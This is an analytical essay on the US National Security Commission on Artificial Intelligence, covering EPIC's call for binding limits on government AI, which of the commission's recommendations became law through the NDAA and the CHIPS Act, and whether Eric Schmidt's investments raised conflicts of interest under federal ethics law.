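NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values* describes the risks of government AI in some detail. Analysts can combine scattered records into a revealing picture of a person's life, private companies hold much of that information, and the law on when officials may obtain it was unsettled. The commissioners acknowledged that police use of facial recognition might be outpacing the rules for it. But they wrote that the commission "will not endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what agencies may do.

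The final report recommended more openness about government AI, tests for fairness and privacy, stronger oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions made with the help of AI. It also recommended that Congress require AI risk and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). A task force would study the remaining problems and recommend legislation, including standards for the government's use of biometric technologies such as facial recognition.

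If Congress had enacted the assessments, they would have legally required agencies to examine a system's risks, but an agency could then still have used the system. Most of the other safeguards were guidance, such as principles, technical standards and advice on staffing, which agencies could adapt or ignore unless ordered to comply. The commission did not ask Congress to prohibit any particular use of AI.

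### EPIC's objection

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which sued the commission over its secrecy, had asked for such prohibitions months earlier. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2020) answered a general request for public input. It is dated 30 September 2020, more than three months before the draft final report, though Winters describes it as a response to that draft. CAIDP (2021), a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, responded to the draft and sought limits on autonomous weapons and biometric surveillance. It arrived on 26 February, three days before the commissioners voted.

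EPIC wanted Congress to ban secret profiling and general-purpose scoring of citizens, and to give people a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision that affected them. It called for "express, binding limits" before the technology developed beyond the government's ability to regulate it. EPIC also pointed out that the commission had drafted 65 pages of legislative language on other subjects, but on ethics had asked Congress for little more than an expert board, shared training materials, and some planning and self-assessment by agencies.

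Two commissioners had explained their reluctance at a public meeting in July 2020. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that people were still learning how to put principles such as fairness into practice, which made it hard to ask Congress to legislate on them. Mignon Clyburn, the former communications regulator, said that laws can stay fixed while the uses of a technology change, so other bodies should share the work. EPIC replied that Congress could set basic limits in a statute and amend them later, while agencies applied them through detailed rules. This is a good answer to Clyburn, and it partly answers Horvitz, because a ban on secret profiling does not require a complete theory of fairness.

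The final report partly satisfied EPIC. EPIC's list of the commission's earlier requests to Congress had not included the mandatory risk assessments, and its senior counsel, John Davisson, told Nextgov that they were among the most important reforms in the report. He also welcomed the call to strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. His praise makes it hard to accept Winters's later charge that the commission made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* correctly makes the narrower criticism that the commission proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact.

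The commission argued that the Constitution, existing privacy rules and independent oversight already constrained agencies, and that these institutions could adapt to AI. It also wanted to preserve the agencies' ability to use the technology, and an overly broad ban could have blocked useful work. But Congress had asked the commission itself to consider ethics, and Davisson was disappointed that it had passed much of that job to the next advisory body. Both sides cited a 2019 NIST study that found facial recognition systems made more errors for some racial groups than for others. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent", but the commission did not propose a law to prohibit any of the same practices in the United States.

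## Influence: which recommendations became law and whether the commission caused it

Admirers and critics both call the commission influential, but the word can mean three things. Access means that the commission's members and staff could make their case to decision-makers. Adoption means that Congress or the President did what the commission recommended. Causation means that without the commission, policy would have been different or would have changed later.

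Access is fairly easy to document, and anyone can read a law to check whether it adopted a recommendation. Causation is harder to establish because it depends on what Congress would otherwise have done, but it matters most in the dispute over private money. If Congress would have passed the same laws anyway, Schmidt's investments and donations may still raise ethical questions, but they did not change those laws.

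### How the commission turned advice into law

At a Washington event in May 2023, Schmidt described how the commission tried to get its recommendations into law (transcript in FDD, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, 2023). He said a friend who had written a doctorate on commissions told him that most fail because people admire the report and then nothing happens. The commission therefore focused on the yearly NDAA, and its staff wrote legislation that members of Congress could insert into it.

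Two House members, James Langevin and Elise Stefanik, were ready to use these drafts. They had put some of the commission's early proposals into the defence act for fiscal 2021 and hoped to add more the next year, Johnson reported in the trade publication MeriTalk in March 2021. They later got nearly a dozen amendments based directly on the commission's advice into the House committee's bill for fiscal 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*. The commission had planned well ahead to promote its report. An internal email that EPIC (2020) obtained argued for extending the commission's term and set aside December 2020 to March 2021 for "socializing our report".

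Schmidt said that former staff who took government jobs were part of the method too, and called them "emissaries". He compared this to business, where a company is more likely to buy from you if one of your people works there. Speaking about the White House earlier, at a commission event in September 2021, he said that officials have to use the right words, and "either they say it, or you write it for them". CNBC quoted the remark in an October 2022 investigation, which Newsio republished.

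A commission could do this without a billionaire chairman, as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission showed. Congress created it in the same defence act to study cybersecurity, and it worked in much the same way. Its co-chair Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative, told the 2023 event that it had copied the idea of drafting legislation from Schmidt's commission. Angus King's office counted 26 of the cyber commission's recommendations in the fiscal 2021 defence act. The commission's former executive director said that about 23 of its 25 or so long-term staff had gone into government. Unlike Schmidt's commission, it also had the advantage of four sitting legislators among its members.

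Schmidt's reputation may still have won his commission a better hearing. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said its report escaped the usual fate of government reports partly "because of who wrote it". The quotation comes from *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile of Schmidt in the magazine The Wire China.

### Why adoption does not prove causation

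The lawmakers who adopted the commission's proposals had also wanted the commission created. Langevin and Stefanik already favoured more federal action on AI, and they helped create the commission to advise on what form that action should take. Without it, they might have taken similar proposals from the Pentagon, a think tank or their own staff.

Other advisers were making similar proposals at the time. Fortune (2020) reported that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the government to spend $25 billion a year on AI research by 2025. The White House had already said it would raise non-defence AI research to $2 billion a year by 2022. The commission later recommended the same amount as the first step in its proposed doubling, so reaching it would have been weak evidence of the commission's influence.

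More than one group can also claim credit for the same law. The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a group of House members, reported on how far its own recommendations had been carried out and counted several parts of the fiscal 2022 defence act, including a provision for a Pentagon officer to recruit people with digital skills. The AI commission had also pressed the government to hire more technologists. If both groups count the provision as a success, at least one may be claiming credit for something that would have happened without it.

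CNBC found that sections of the commission's draft legislation had passed into law word for word. This is good evidence that the commission caused the wording, though Congress might have legislated on the subject anyway with different wording. A sponsor's statement that an amendment came from the commission is also useful evidence, as is the fact that nobody else was making the same proposal. A meeting between Schmidt and a senator shows only that he had access to the senator.

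Gallagher cited research finding that politicians usually create commissions to look busy, and he named Schmidt's as an exception. If most commissions achieve nothing, one that had dozens of its provisions enacted probably made some difference. But lawmakers who create a commission to act on its advice will adopt more of that advice than lawmakers who create one to avoid acting, so comparing it with other commissions exaggerates what the commission contributed.

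### What happened to eight recommendations

| Recommendation | Outcome by late 2026 | Status | Legal provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | Pilot since January 2024; no permanent basis in law | Partly adopted | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, section 5106 (planning task force only) |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by fiscal 2026 | Roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | Not adopted | None |
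| Subsidies for making chips in the United States | $52 billion and a 25 per cent tax credit | Adopted | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, title XCIX; CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| Pentagon AI reorganisation | AI centre raised in rank, then merged into a new office | Partly adopted | Fiscal 2021 NDAA, sections 232 and 233 |
| Technology Competitiveness Council | No such council | Not adopted | None |
| National Technology Foundation | A technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead | Partly adopted | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
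| Digital Service Academy | No academy; a Pentagon scholarship programme with a similar name | Not adopted | None for the academy; fiscal 2023 NDAA, section 1535, for the scholarships |
| More green cards and new visas | No increase | Not adopted | None |

Congress ordered a plan for the research resource, a shared computing service, in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. Researchers at Stanford University had been campaigning for a "national research cloud" since early 2020, so the commission was one of several advocates. The National Science Foundation began a two-year pilot in January 2024, according to Axios (2024).

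The House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the National AI Research Resource in law, in September 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it. The committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0 in June 2026. A Senate bill, the *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), had got no further than its introduction in April. The National Science Foundation has meanwhile gone ahead without a permanent statute, announcing in September 2026 an operations centre that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). The current administration has expanded the service, but without a statute a later one could close it just as easily.

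The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which promoted AI across the armed forces, answerable to the department's top leadership and gave it a board of advisers. Johnson lists both changes among the commission's recommendations. The Pentagon folded the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022. In August 2025 it placed that office under its head of research and engineering, which undid much of the rise in rank that the commission had wanted.

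Congress also made the Pentagon respond to the rest of the commission's advice. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, an entry in a database of AI laws, says the department had to report on the recommendations and on the money spent on each. For two years, the department had to say whether it would carry them out, but it could decline to do so.

Reversals of this kind are common enough that a count of laws passed can overstate a commission's lasting effect. CSC 2.0 (2026), the private successor to the cyber commission, tracks that commission's proposals and found that nearly a quarter of those once fully implemented had since lost that status.

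The commission proposed a technology council of senior officials. Schmidt said at a 2023 event that White House leadership on AI was "not yet a solved problem". That autumn, Yll Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, asked the Senate for the same council in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*. President Trump later made the investor David Sacks his AI and crypto "czar", but this created a single adviser rather than the proposed council.

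The cyber commission made a similar request, and Congress created a National Cyber Director in the White House on its advice. Gallagher considered this one of the commission's biggest achievements. Schmidt had money and exceptional access, and he kept campaigning for his council for years after his commission closed, but he did not get it.

**The technology foundation.** In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress gave the National Science Foundation a Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships instead of creating the proposed foundation. The directorate supports the same kind of work between basic research and commercial products, but it has no separate director appointed by the President.

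The Digital Service Academy would have been an accredited, tuition-free university whose graduates owed the government five years of work (Sheriff and Halm, 2021, *The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*). The Pentagon's later "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" is a much smaller program that meets part of the same need by paying for students to attend existing universities in return for service.

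Schmidt was still calling for immigration reform in 2023, and Bajraktari asked Congress to raise the cap on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners temporarily. Policy has since become more restrictive. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions.

According to Sheriff and Halm, the final report made more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them within the remit of the House Armed Services Committee. Langevin and Stefanik sat on that committee and could put modest changes to the Pentagon into a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. They could not do the same for immigration law or for tens of billions in civilian research money. With the large exception of the chip subsidies, the commission did best where it had committed sponsors and a convenient bill, and its chairman's access made little visible difference elsewhere.

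### The commission's claims about itself

On 22 September 2021 the commission wrote on Twitter, in a post that Winters reproduces, that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills--some already law". The post named no bills, and "inspired" could include a bill that borrowed one idea and never reached a vote. Northrop gives a more useful figure of 54 "pieces of legislation" written by the commission and signed into law by June 2022. These were almost certainly provisions within a few large acts, since Congress did not pass 54 separate AI laws. Schmidt estimated in 2023 that "something like two-thirds" of the text his staff had drafted was in the NDAA.

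The three figures measure different things, so they cannot be checked against one another. Together with the amendments that Defense Daily reported, they are strong evidence that Congress adopted dozens of provisions. They do not show how important the provisions were, because an order to write a report counts as much as a new agency.

Schmidt made a much larger claim at the September 2021 event, saying that one bill then before Congress had been "modified by $200 billion dollars" and that the commission's staff had "essentially enabled" this. CNBC did not name the bill in its account. The best fit is the United States Innovation and Competition Act, a package of about $250 billion that the Senate had passed that June and that later became the CHIPS and Science Act.

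If Schmidt meant that bill, he was crediting his staff with about four-fifths of it, which is not believable. The package included chip subsidies that other lawmakers had proposed in 2020 and research funding that Senator Chuck Schumer had proposed in 2019. The bill was also still stuck in the House when Schmidt spoke, and much of its money was only authorised. An authorisation permits a programme and caps its budget, but agencies cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it in a separate law.

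CNBC made a similar mistake when it wrote that the fiscal 2023 defence act "included" $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations. Congress did not pass that act until December 2022, two months after the article appeared. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the $75 million was in the Senate's version of the bill. This line is not enough to support CNBC's broader statement that the commission steered "billions" to industry.

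Schmidt said that a parallel team had "similar impact" on secret legislation, meaning the classified annexes that direct and fund intelligence agencies. This claim is impossible to check. A person close to him told CNBC that the question could not be answered publicly, and that members of Congress and their staff had decided what to include.

### The $32 billion figure in the Senate

In the autumn of 2023 Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private forums on AI for their colleagues. Schmidt attended the first and spoke at the one on national security (Schmidt, in *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*). Bajraktari submitted a statement to another. His first request was that Congress appropriate $32 billion for non-defence AI research, "as recommended by NSCAI", and he thanked all four senators for championing the commission's strategy.

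In May 2024, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions. They urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year" in non-defence AI spending as soon as possible, and cited the commission's final report as the source. They also wanted emergency funding to close the gap between current spending and that level.

There is little doubt that the $32 billion figure came from the commission. Schmidt and Bajraktari were only two of the more than 150 experts who took part in the forums, but the senators attributed the figure to the commission, and nobody else is likely to have arrived at exactly that sum, which came from doubling $1 billion five times. Without the commission, the senators would probably have asked for a different amount.

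The commission wanted $32 billion for AI research and development. The senators kept that figure but made it a target for "AI innovation", and their priorities for the money included repairs to the buildings of the federal standards agency, new computers for the office that enforces export controls, and help for local election officials. Some of these may be good uses of public money, but the commission had not counted their cost in its total.

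The roadmap was also only advice from four senators to their colleagues. The blogger thezvi, in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, objected that the senators had adopted the commission's $32 billion figure without a budget to support it. Reaching the target on the commission's schedule would have required spending to rise almost tenfold from its fiscal 2025 level in a single year. The commission clearly caused the senators to request the money, but the request did not produce it.

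### Did Schmidt cause the CHIPS and Science Act?

The commission's influence on the chip subsidies is harder to judge. Congress approved larger subsidies than the commission had proposed, and Schmidt campaigned for the bill while he had money in chip companies (see "Conflict of interest: what the commissioners owned and what they had to disclose"). The fullest account of his role is *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group critical of the large technology companies.

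In 2019 Schumer announced a plan for $100 billion in technology research and said he had "received input" from Schmidt. Schumer and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the plan in 2020 as the Endless Frontier Act, which died in committee. In April 2021 Schmidt and a group of former security officials wrote to President Biden in support of the bill and of money for chips. Schumer and Khanna reintroduced the bill a week later, and the Senate then made it part of a larger package. Senator Michael Bennet said his amendments to the package drew on the commission's recommendations. After the Senate passed the package, Schmidt told Nikkei Asia that the commission had "played a big role".

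He kept pressing for the legislation while the House delayed. In 2022 he signed a letter to congressional leaders, joined a panel that the Commerce Secretary had assembled to support the legislation, and argued for it in the *Wall Street Journal*. He and his wife also donated regularly to Schumer and Khanna, and he had given more than $3 million to a campaign fund linked to Schumer.

America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund that Schmidt helped finance, paid at least $140,000 in lobbying fees that year. Its spokesperson said the fund had applauded the act but "did not lobby for its passage". The fees do not show which bill the lobbyists worked on, but the fund was posting online appeals to "act now" on chips at about the same time.

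This is strong evidence of access but weaker evidence that Schmidt caused the subsidies, because others had proposed them before the commission's final report. In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, which would have paid companies to build chip plants in the United States. Congress put the framework of that programme into the fiscal 2021 defence act, which became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report. The commission advised Congress throughout 2020 and may have helped at that stage, but by March 2021 the main decision left was how much money to provide.

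Congress had other reasons to fund chip makers. A worldwide chip shortage was stopping production at American car plants, as the commission itself pointed out. The chip makers that would receive the grants were lobbying for them. Members of both parties also worried about relying on factories in Taiwan that China might attack or blockade. Support for the package was too broad to depend on one adviser. It passed the Senate by 68 to 32 in 2021, and the final version passed by 64 to 33 in July 2022, with 17 Republicans in favour.

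A defender of the Tech Transparency Project's account could reply that the commission helped create the worry about China. Northrop notes that Congress did not mention China when it set up the commission, whereas the final report named it more than 600 times. Paul Lekas, a former member of the commission's staff, told her that its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense". Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, thought the report exaggerated China's strength and that the United States had a lasting lead. The commissioners could therefore have described the contest differently, and their description may have helped win support for expensive legislation. Yet concern about Chinese technology was already strong in Washington. The government restricted American sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, two months after the commission began work.

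The Tech Transparency Project also conflates two parts of the act that had different origins. It describes the $52 billion for chips as a core provision of the Endless Frontier Act, but that bill was originally about research funding, and the chip money came from Cornyn and Warner's proposal. Schmidt's documented influence is mostly on the research provisions, through his advice to Schumer in 2019 and Bennet's use of the commission's recommendations.

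Even there, some of the group's evidence is weak. The group points out that the act's $10 billion for regional technology hubs echoed what America's Frontier Fund had asked for in 2022, but the Endless Frontier Act had included such hubs in 2020, before the fund existed.

Congress would very probably have subsidised chip plants without Schmidt or the commission. The research provisions might have been different without them, but Congress was slowest to fund those provisions. The four senators' 2024 roadmap listed the regional hubs and the new technology directorate among the parts of the act not yet fully funded.

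## Conflict of interest: what the commissioners owned and what they had to disclose

Schmidt advised the government to spend more on AI while he was investing in AI companies. That was a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because his public duties could affect his own finances, whatever his motives. It may still have been legal, because Congress has made only some conflicts a crime. The legal test depends on how narrow an official's advice was and what the official owned at the time.

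### What the law prohibits

The main rule is section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code. It bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" if they know they have a financial interest in it. Advice and recommendations count as taking part, so a commissioner could break the law without deciding anything. Officials must also count the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, and any organisation they serve as an officer, director, trustee or employee. Warren (2022), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, gives the penalties as up to five years in prison or a civil fine of up to $110,107 for each violation.

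The hardest term to apply to an advisory body is "particular matter". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) limits the term to matters focused on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". A bill or policy can qualify if it is narrow enough, but "broad policy options" do not. *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a training handout from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees federal ethics rules, sorts dozens of examples into three groups.

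| Type of matter | Examples | Can section 208 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | An advisory panel on federal tax reform; a proposal for broad health care reform | No |
| Particular matter affecting a whole class | A rule for the meat packing industry; recommended changes to how Medicare pays health care providers | Yes |
| Particular matter involving specific parties | A government contract; a review of a merger between two companies | Yes |

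The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1978 that section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, covers a discrete recommendation "even though its outcome may have a rather broad impact".

### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* groups the government's tools under disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. Disqualification, also called recusal, means staying out of the matter, and divestiture means selling the asset.

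High-level officials file detailed financial reports that the public can read, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure by Federal Officials and Publication of Disclosure Reports*. Most special government employees, the part-time officials who include many advisory committee members, instead file a confidential form that ethics officials use to look for conflicts but nobody outside the government can see. The Department of Defense's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024) says that special government employees have to file the public version only on "very rare occasions". Public Citizen, an advocacy group, notes that administrations of both parties have faced questions about how they used this type of appointment.

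Committee members file financial disclosure reports before their first appointment and every year afterwards, according to the Department of the Interior's *DOI Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2020). The Department of Commerce's *DOC Ethics FACA Training* (2026) notes that the ethics rules apply even on days when a member does no government work. They also cover unpaid members, so a commissioner could not avoid them by declining a salary.

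An official with a conflict may still take part if the person responsible for the appointment grants a waiver. One kind requires a written decision, made in advance, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Another is only for special government employees on committees covered by FACA, the law on advisory committees. It requires a written statement that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either waiver, though the agency can remove some details. (For later advisers' waivers, see "The same routes under other donors and another administration".)

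Committee members often receive waivers, according to NIST's *2021 Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*. The *2012 Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* says that members automatically receive a waiver for their private employer's interests but need a separate one for other financial interests. An executive could therefore advise on policies that affect their company, but might need a separate waiver if they owned shares in it.

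### Which rules applied to the commissioners

The commission's founding law made its members federal employees. Warren described them as special government employees, which is consistent with the law because special government employees are a type of federal employee. This part-time status also fits because most commissioners had full-time jobs elsewhere. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, an investigation by the advocacy group Tech Transparency Project, also says that Schmidt and many others at the commission were special government employees.

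Warren's evidence on this point is weak because she relied on a general Pentagon guide to the department's advisory committees, but the commission was an independent body.

In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, President Trump (2018) objected that members of Congress would choose 12 of the 15 commissioners. He argued that the commission therefore could not belong to the executive branch, and said his administration would treat it as "an independent entity". On that view, executive branch ethics rules might not have covered the commissioners.

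The federal conflict-of-interest rules in Section 208 very probably applied to the commissioners. The section covers "any independent agency" as well as the executive branch, and a federal court later treated the commission as an executive agency when it ruled on public access to its records. The commission also collected ethics forms from its members, which would have made little sense if it thought they were exempt.

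It is less clear who could have granted Schmidt a waiver. The law gives that power to the official responsible for the appointment, and Mac Thornberry, a member of Congress, had appointed him. According to EPIC, the advocacy group that sued the commission, the commission argued in court that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply to it, until it lost in June 2020. Using the waiver for advisory committee members before then would have undercut that argument.

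### What Schmidt owned

In November 2020 EPIC learned from records released in its lawsuit that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics form. EPIC said such forms usually run to a dozen pages at most. *Eric Schmidt Inc*, a critical investigation of his business network, puts the average for the commissioners at five pages. The government withheld the form, so the public cannot check what Schmidt listed.

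Outsiders have had to rely on tax filings, investment databases and press reports to identify Schmidt's holdings. The largest known holding, and the most public, was his stake in Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Eric Schmidt Inc* puts it at about $11.5 billion in 2023, including shares owned by his family trust and foundations. At that value, a 1 per cent rise in the share price would have been worth about $115 million. Schmidt was also a technical adviser to Alphabet until February 2020, through most of the commission's first year of work.

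Critics have paid more attention to Schmidt's smaller investments, many of them made through Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm he co-founded. The table shows the main examples from Warren's letter, *Eric Schmidt Inc* and the Tech Transparency Project.

| Company or fund | Schmidt's connection | Connection to the government or the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion Defense | Innovation Endeavors invested | The Air Force selected it for contracts worth up to $950 million |
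| Duality Technologies | Innovation Endeavors or another fund, Team8, invested | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose it in March 2021 to lead an encryption project |
| Beacon | He invested personally | No contract mentioned; it uses AI to manage freight |
| Covariant | A fund he had invested in, Radical Ventures, bought a stake | The commission's final report cited it favourably |
| Hillhouse Capital | His foundation put nearly $17 million into a connected fund | The final report named it as an example of Chinese competition |

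Rebellion Defense best fits the critics' concern, because it sells AI systems to the Defense Department. But the $950 million was a ceiling, and Warren's letter does not say how much the company received. The Air Force ran that competition, and DARPA chose Duality. Warren cites no evidence that Schmidt took part in either decision. If he had, those would have been the clearest cases under section 208, because a contract is a particular matter involving specific parties.

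The sources disagree about how Schmidt's money reached Duality. Warren says it came from Innovation Endeavors, while *Eric Schmidt Inc* traces it through Team8, a cybersecurity fund. An interest held through a fund can still count, but its size depends on his share of that fund, which neither source gives.

Covariant, which makes AI software for robots, is an unusual case because the commission's own report named it among the firms that might "win the market" for the software behind the next wave of industrial robots. Such praise could help a start-up raise money, but it is much less than a contract. *Eric Schmidt Inc* does not show that Schmidt wrote the passage or asked for it.

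*Eric Schmidt Inc* also counts at least 57 investments in AI companies by Schmidt or Innovation Endeavors while he was running the commission. The figure comes from Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. It counts investments rather than companies, so the same company could appear more than once. It may also be too low, because Schmidt put money into several other funds. The count doesn't include dollar amounts or identify which companies sold to the government, so it shows that he remained an active AI investor but not how much he stood to gain from the commission's advice.

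Similarly, Warren does not say how much of her figure of more than $2 billion was Schmidt's money and how much was his business partners'.

### How closely he was involved

Schmidt almost certainly took part in the commission's work "personally and substantially". He chaired it, and the released emails, which begin with Schmidt and Bajraktari (2019), *Request for the extension of the Commission's mandate*, show him working on legislation within months of the first meeting.

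In April 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer sent Schmidt a draft bill for $100 billion in technology research and asked for his thoughts. The draft covered AI, chips, data centres and biotechnology, and offered support for start-ups. Schmidt forwarded it to the commission's executive director and asked for a written response, adding that they should see "if we can help them with priorities".

A week later another commissioner, Jason Matheny, told his colleagues about a Senate bill to spend $2.2 billion on AI over five years. Schmidt replied, "Presumably we should offer a strong statement of support?" and added that they should discuss it. The commissioners on that email included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Most of the money would have gone to universities and national laboratories, so any benefit to their companies, or to Schmidt's, would have been indirect.

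### The Chinese investment fund

In 2019 the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a non-profit that the couple control, invested nearly $17 million in Gaoling Feeder Ltd, which passes investors' money to a larger fund run by Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm. Hillhouse's investments included the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu, and it had led a $55 million funding round for Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use. The Tech Transparency Project found the Schmidt fund's investment in tax filings. The latest filing it had seen by April 2024 still listed the investment at more than $16 million.

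Section 208 treats the financial interests of an organisation as an official's own if the official serves as its officer, director or trustee. If Schmidt held one of those posts at the foundation, its investment counted as his under section 208, even though a foundation's assets do not belong to its founders.

The investment in Hillhouse does not fit the theory that Schmidt used the commission to enrich himself. The commission wanted the United States to outcompete China and restrict China's access to advanced technology, which would have been more likely to hurt Hillhouse's companies than help them. The Tech Transparency Project makes the fairer point that Schmidt was warning the public about China's AI industry while his foundation had money in it, which people weighing his warnings might have wanted to know.

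The group also obtained emails about a trip Schmidt made to China in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet there "in a personal capacity", and a research director replied that the staff would be happy to help. Separate ethics rules bar officials from using government staff for private business. The emails do not show what the staff suggested, and the commission's work also covered AI in China, so it is hard to say how far this help served a private purpose.

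### The other commissioners

Other commissioners besides Schmidt also had something to gain. Under Section 208, the interests of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have counted as those of the four commissioners who worked there. All four companies could have benefited if the government rented more computing power, as the commission recommended for the shared research service it proposed.

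Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, had a mix of roles more like Schmidt's. His entry in NSCAI (2020), a set of draft biographies from December 2018, lists him as a director of several technology companies, including the secure messaging firm Wickr, and as a member of an advisory board at Cubic's defence business. Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon official, was a consultant at Cypress International.

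When the commission began, the public could see most of these connections because they were the members' jobs, but not how many shares each member owned or which subjects, if any, ethics officials had told members to avoid.

### Was the $32 billion recommendation a "particular matter"?

Warren wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission's recommendations could direct money to him and his business partners. Her main example was the call for $32 billion a year in federal AI research. The Office of Government Ethics' handout gives a three-step test for deciding whether such a recommendation falls under section 208.

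1. Is the matter directed at a group of people or organisations? The $32 billion arguably was, since it would have gone to those doing AI research.
2. Is the group discrete and identifiable for some reason other than the matter itself, such as being a single industry or profession? This is doubtful. AI researchers work in universities, national laboratories, hospitals, carmakers and software companies, and what they mainly share is the subject of the recommendation.
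3. Would the matter affect the group differently from the general population? It would, because researchers would receive the money.

Under the second answer, the $32 billion target looks more like tax reform than a rule for meat packers. A critic could reply that AI companies now form an economic sector, and that a sector counts as a class in the handout. But a prosecutor would also need to show that the spending would directly and predictably affect something Schmidt owned, and a general increase in research funding might never reach his companies.

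The commission's call for perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip production fits the legal definition much better. Chip makers are a recognisable industry, and they would receive the subsidies directly. Schmidt later campaigned for the subsidies while he had money in chip companies. His ethics form could be checked for which of those stakes, if any, he held when the commission voted.

Even here he would have had a defence, because the handout says that officials generally do not have to break a broad matter into smaller parts, and the final report was a national strategy that covered everything from schools to nuclear weapons. This defence is weaker for the commission's narrower proposals, since a draft law to help one industry is much harder to describe as broad policy. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) had a separate chapter on AI hardware and 5G mobile networks and an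 appendix of draft legislation.

The law therefore does little to help Warren on the recommendation she stressed most, but it may be more relevant to one she emphasized less in her letter.

### Warren's questions to the Pentagon

Warren sent her letter on 13 December 2022, more than a year after the commission closed, and asked Austin to answer ten questions by 17 January 2023. The questions covered the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon advisory body that Schmidt had also chaired.

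She asked how the department checked members' investments, whether it had referred any concerns to ethics officials or its inspector general, and whether it had told anyone to sell assets or step aside. She requested copies of any waivers for Schmidt or other members. She also asked about Innovation Endeavors' investments in Pentagon contractors, complaints about board members, and changes that followed a 2021 review of the department's advisory boards.

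She asked whether the Pentagon had known about Schmidt's stake in Beacon, although her letter had already said that he disclosed it to the government. The Pentagon might not have known if he reported the stake to the commission and the commission did not pass the information on. This points to a problem with addressing the letter to Austin. He was responsible for the Defense Innovation Board, but the commission had been independent, so he may not have had its ethics records or the authority to grant its waivers.

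No public answer to the ten questions seems to exist. In July 2023, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) listed the letter among her past work without mentioning a reply. That September, Warren (2023) again cited Schmidt's connections from the commission in a letter to the Pentagon's head of research. She quoted a Pentagon reply from July, but that reply concerned the Office of Strategic Capital, which works with private investors.

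Warren also proposed the Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, which would put special government employees under the same ethics laws as regular staff. The bill would require agencies to publish ethics and recusal information about committee members, which would have answered several of the questions she asked by letter.

### How good are the replies?

By Warren's own account, Schmidt disclosed his Beacon holdings to the officials responsible for reviewing them, and the 38-page form suggests that he reported a great deal more. This is a good answer to the charge that he hid his investments from the government, but it does not show what ethics officials did with the information. If they told him to stay out of certain discussions and he did, the system worked as Congress intended, but the public has no record of whether that happened.

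They can also say that nobody has found that he broke the law. Warren's letter cites no such finding, and her strongest language is about "the appearance" of profiteering. This defense would be stronger if an independent body had examined his form, his investments and the commission's drafts together, but there is no public sign that one did.

A third reply is that few people understand AI well and own nothing connected with it. This is partly true, since many leading researchers worked for technology companies. But there is less evidence than is often assumed that ethics rules drive such people away. IDA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the government, reviewed the literature in 2015 and found that claims about the rules deterring scientists and engineers generally rested on anecdotes. The commission also had members from universities and research institutes who could have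 led its work on subjects where Schmidt had investments.

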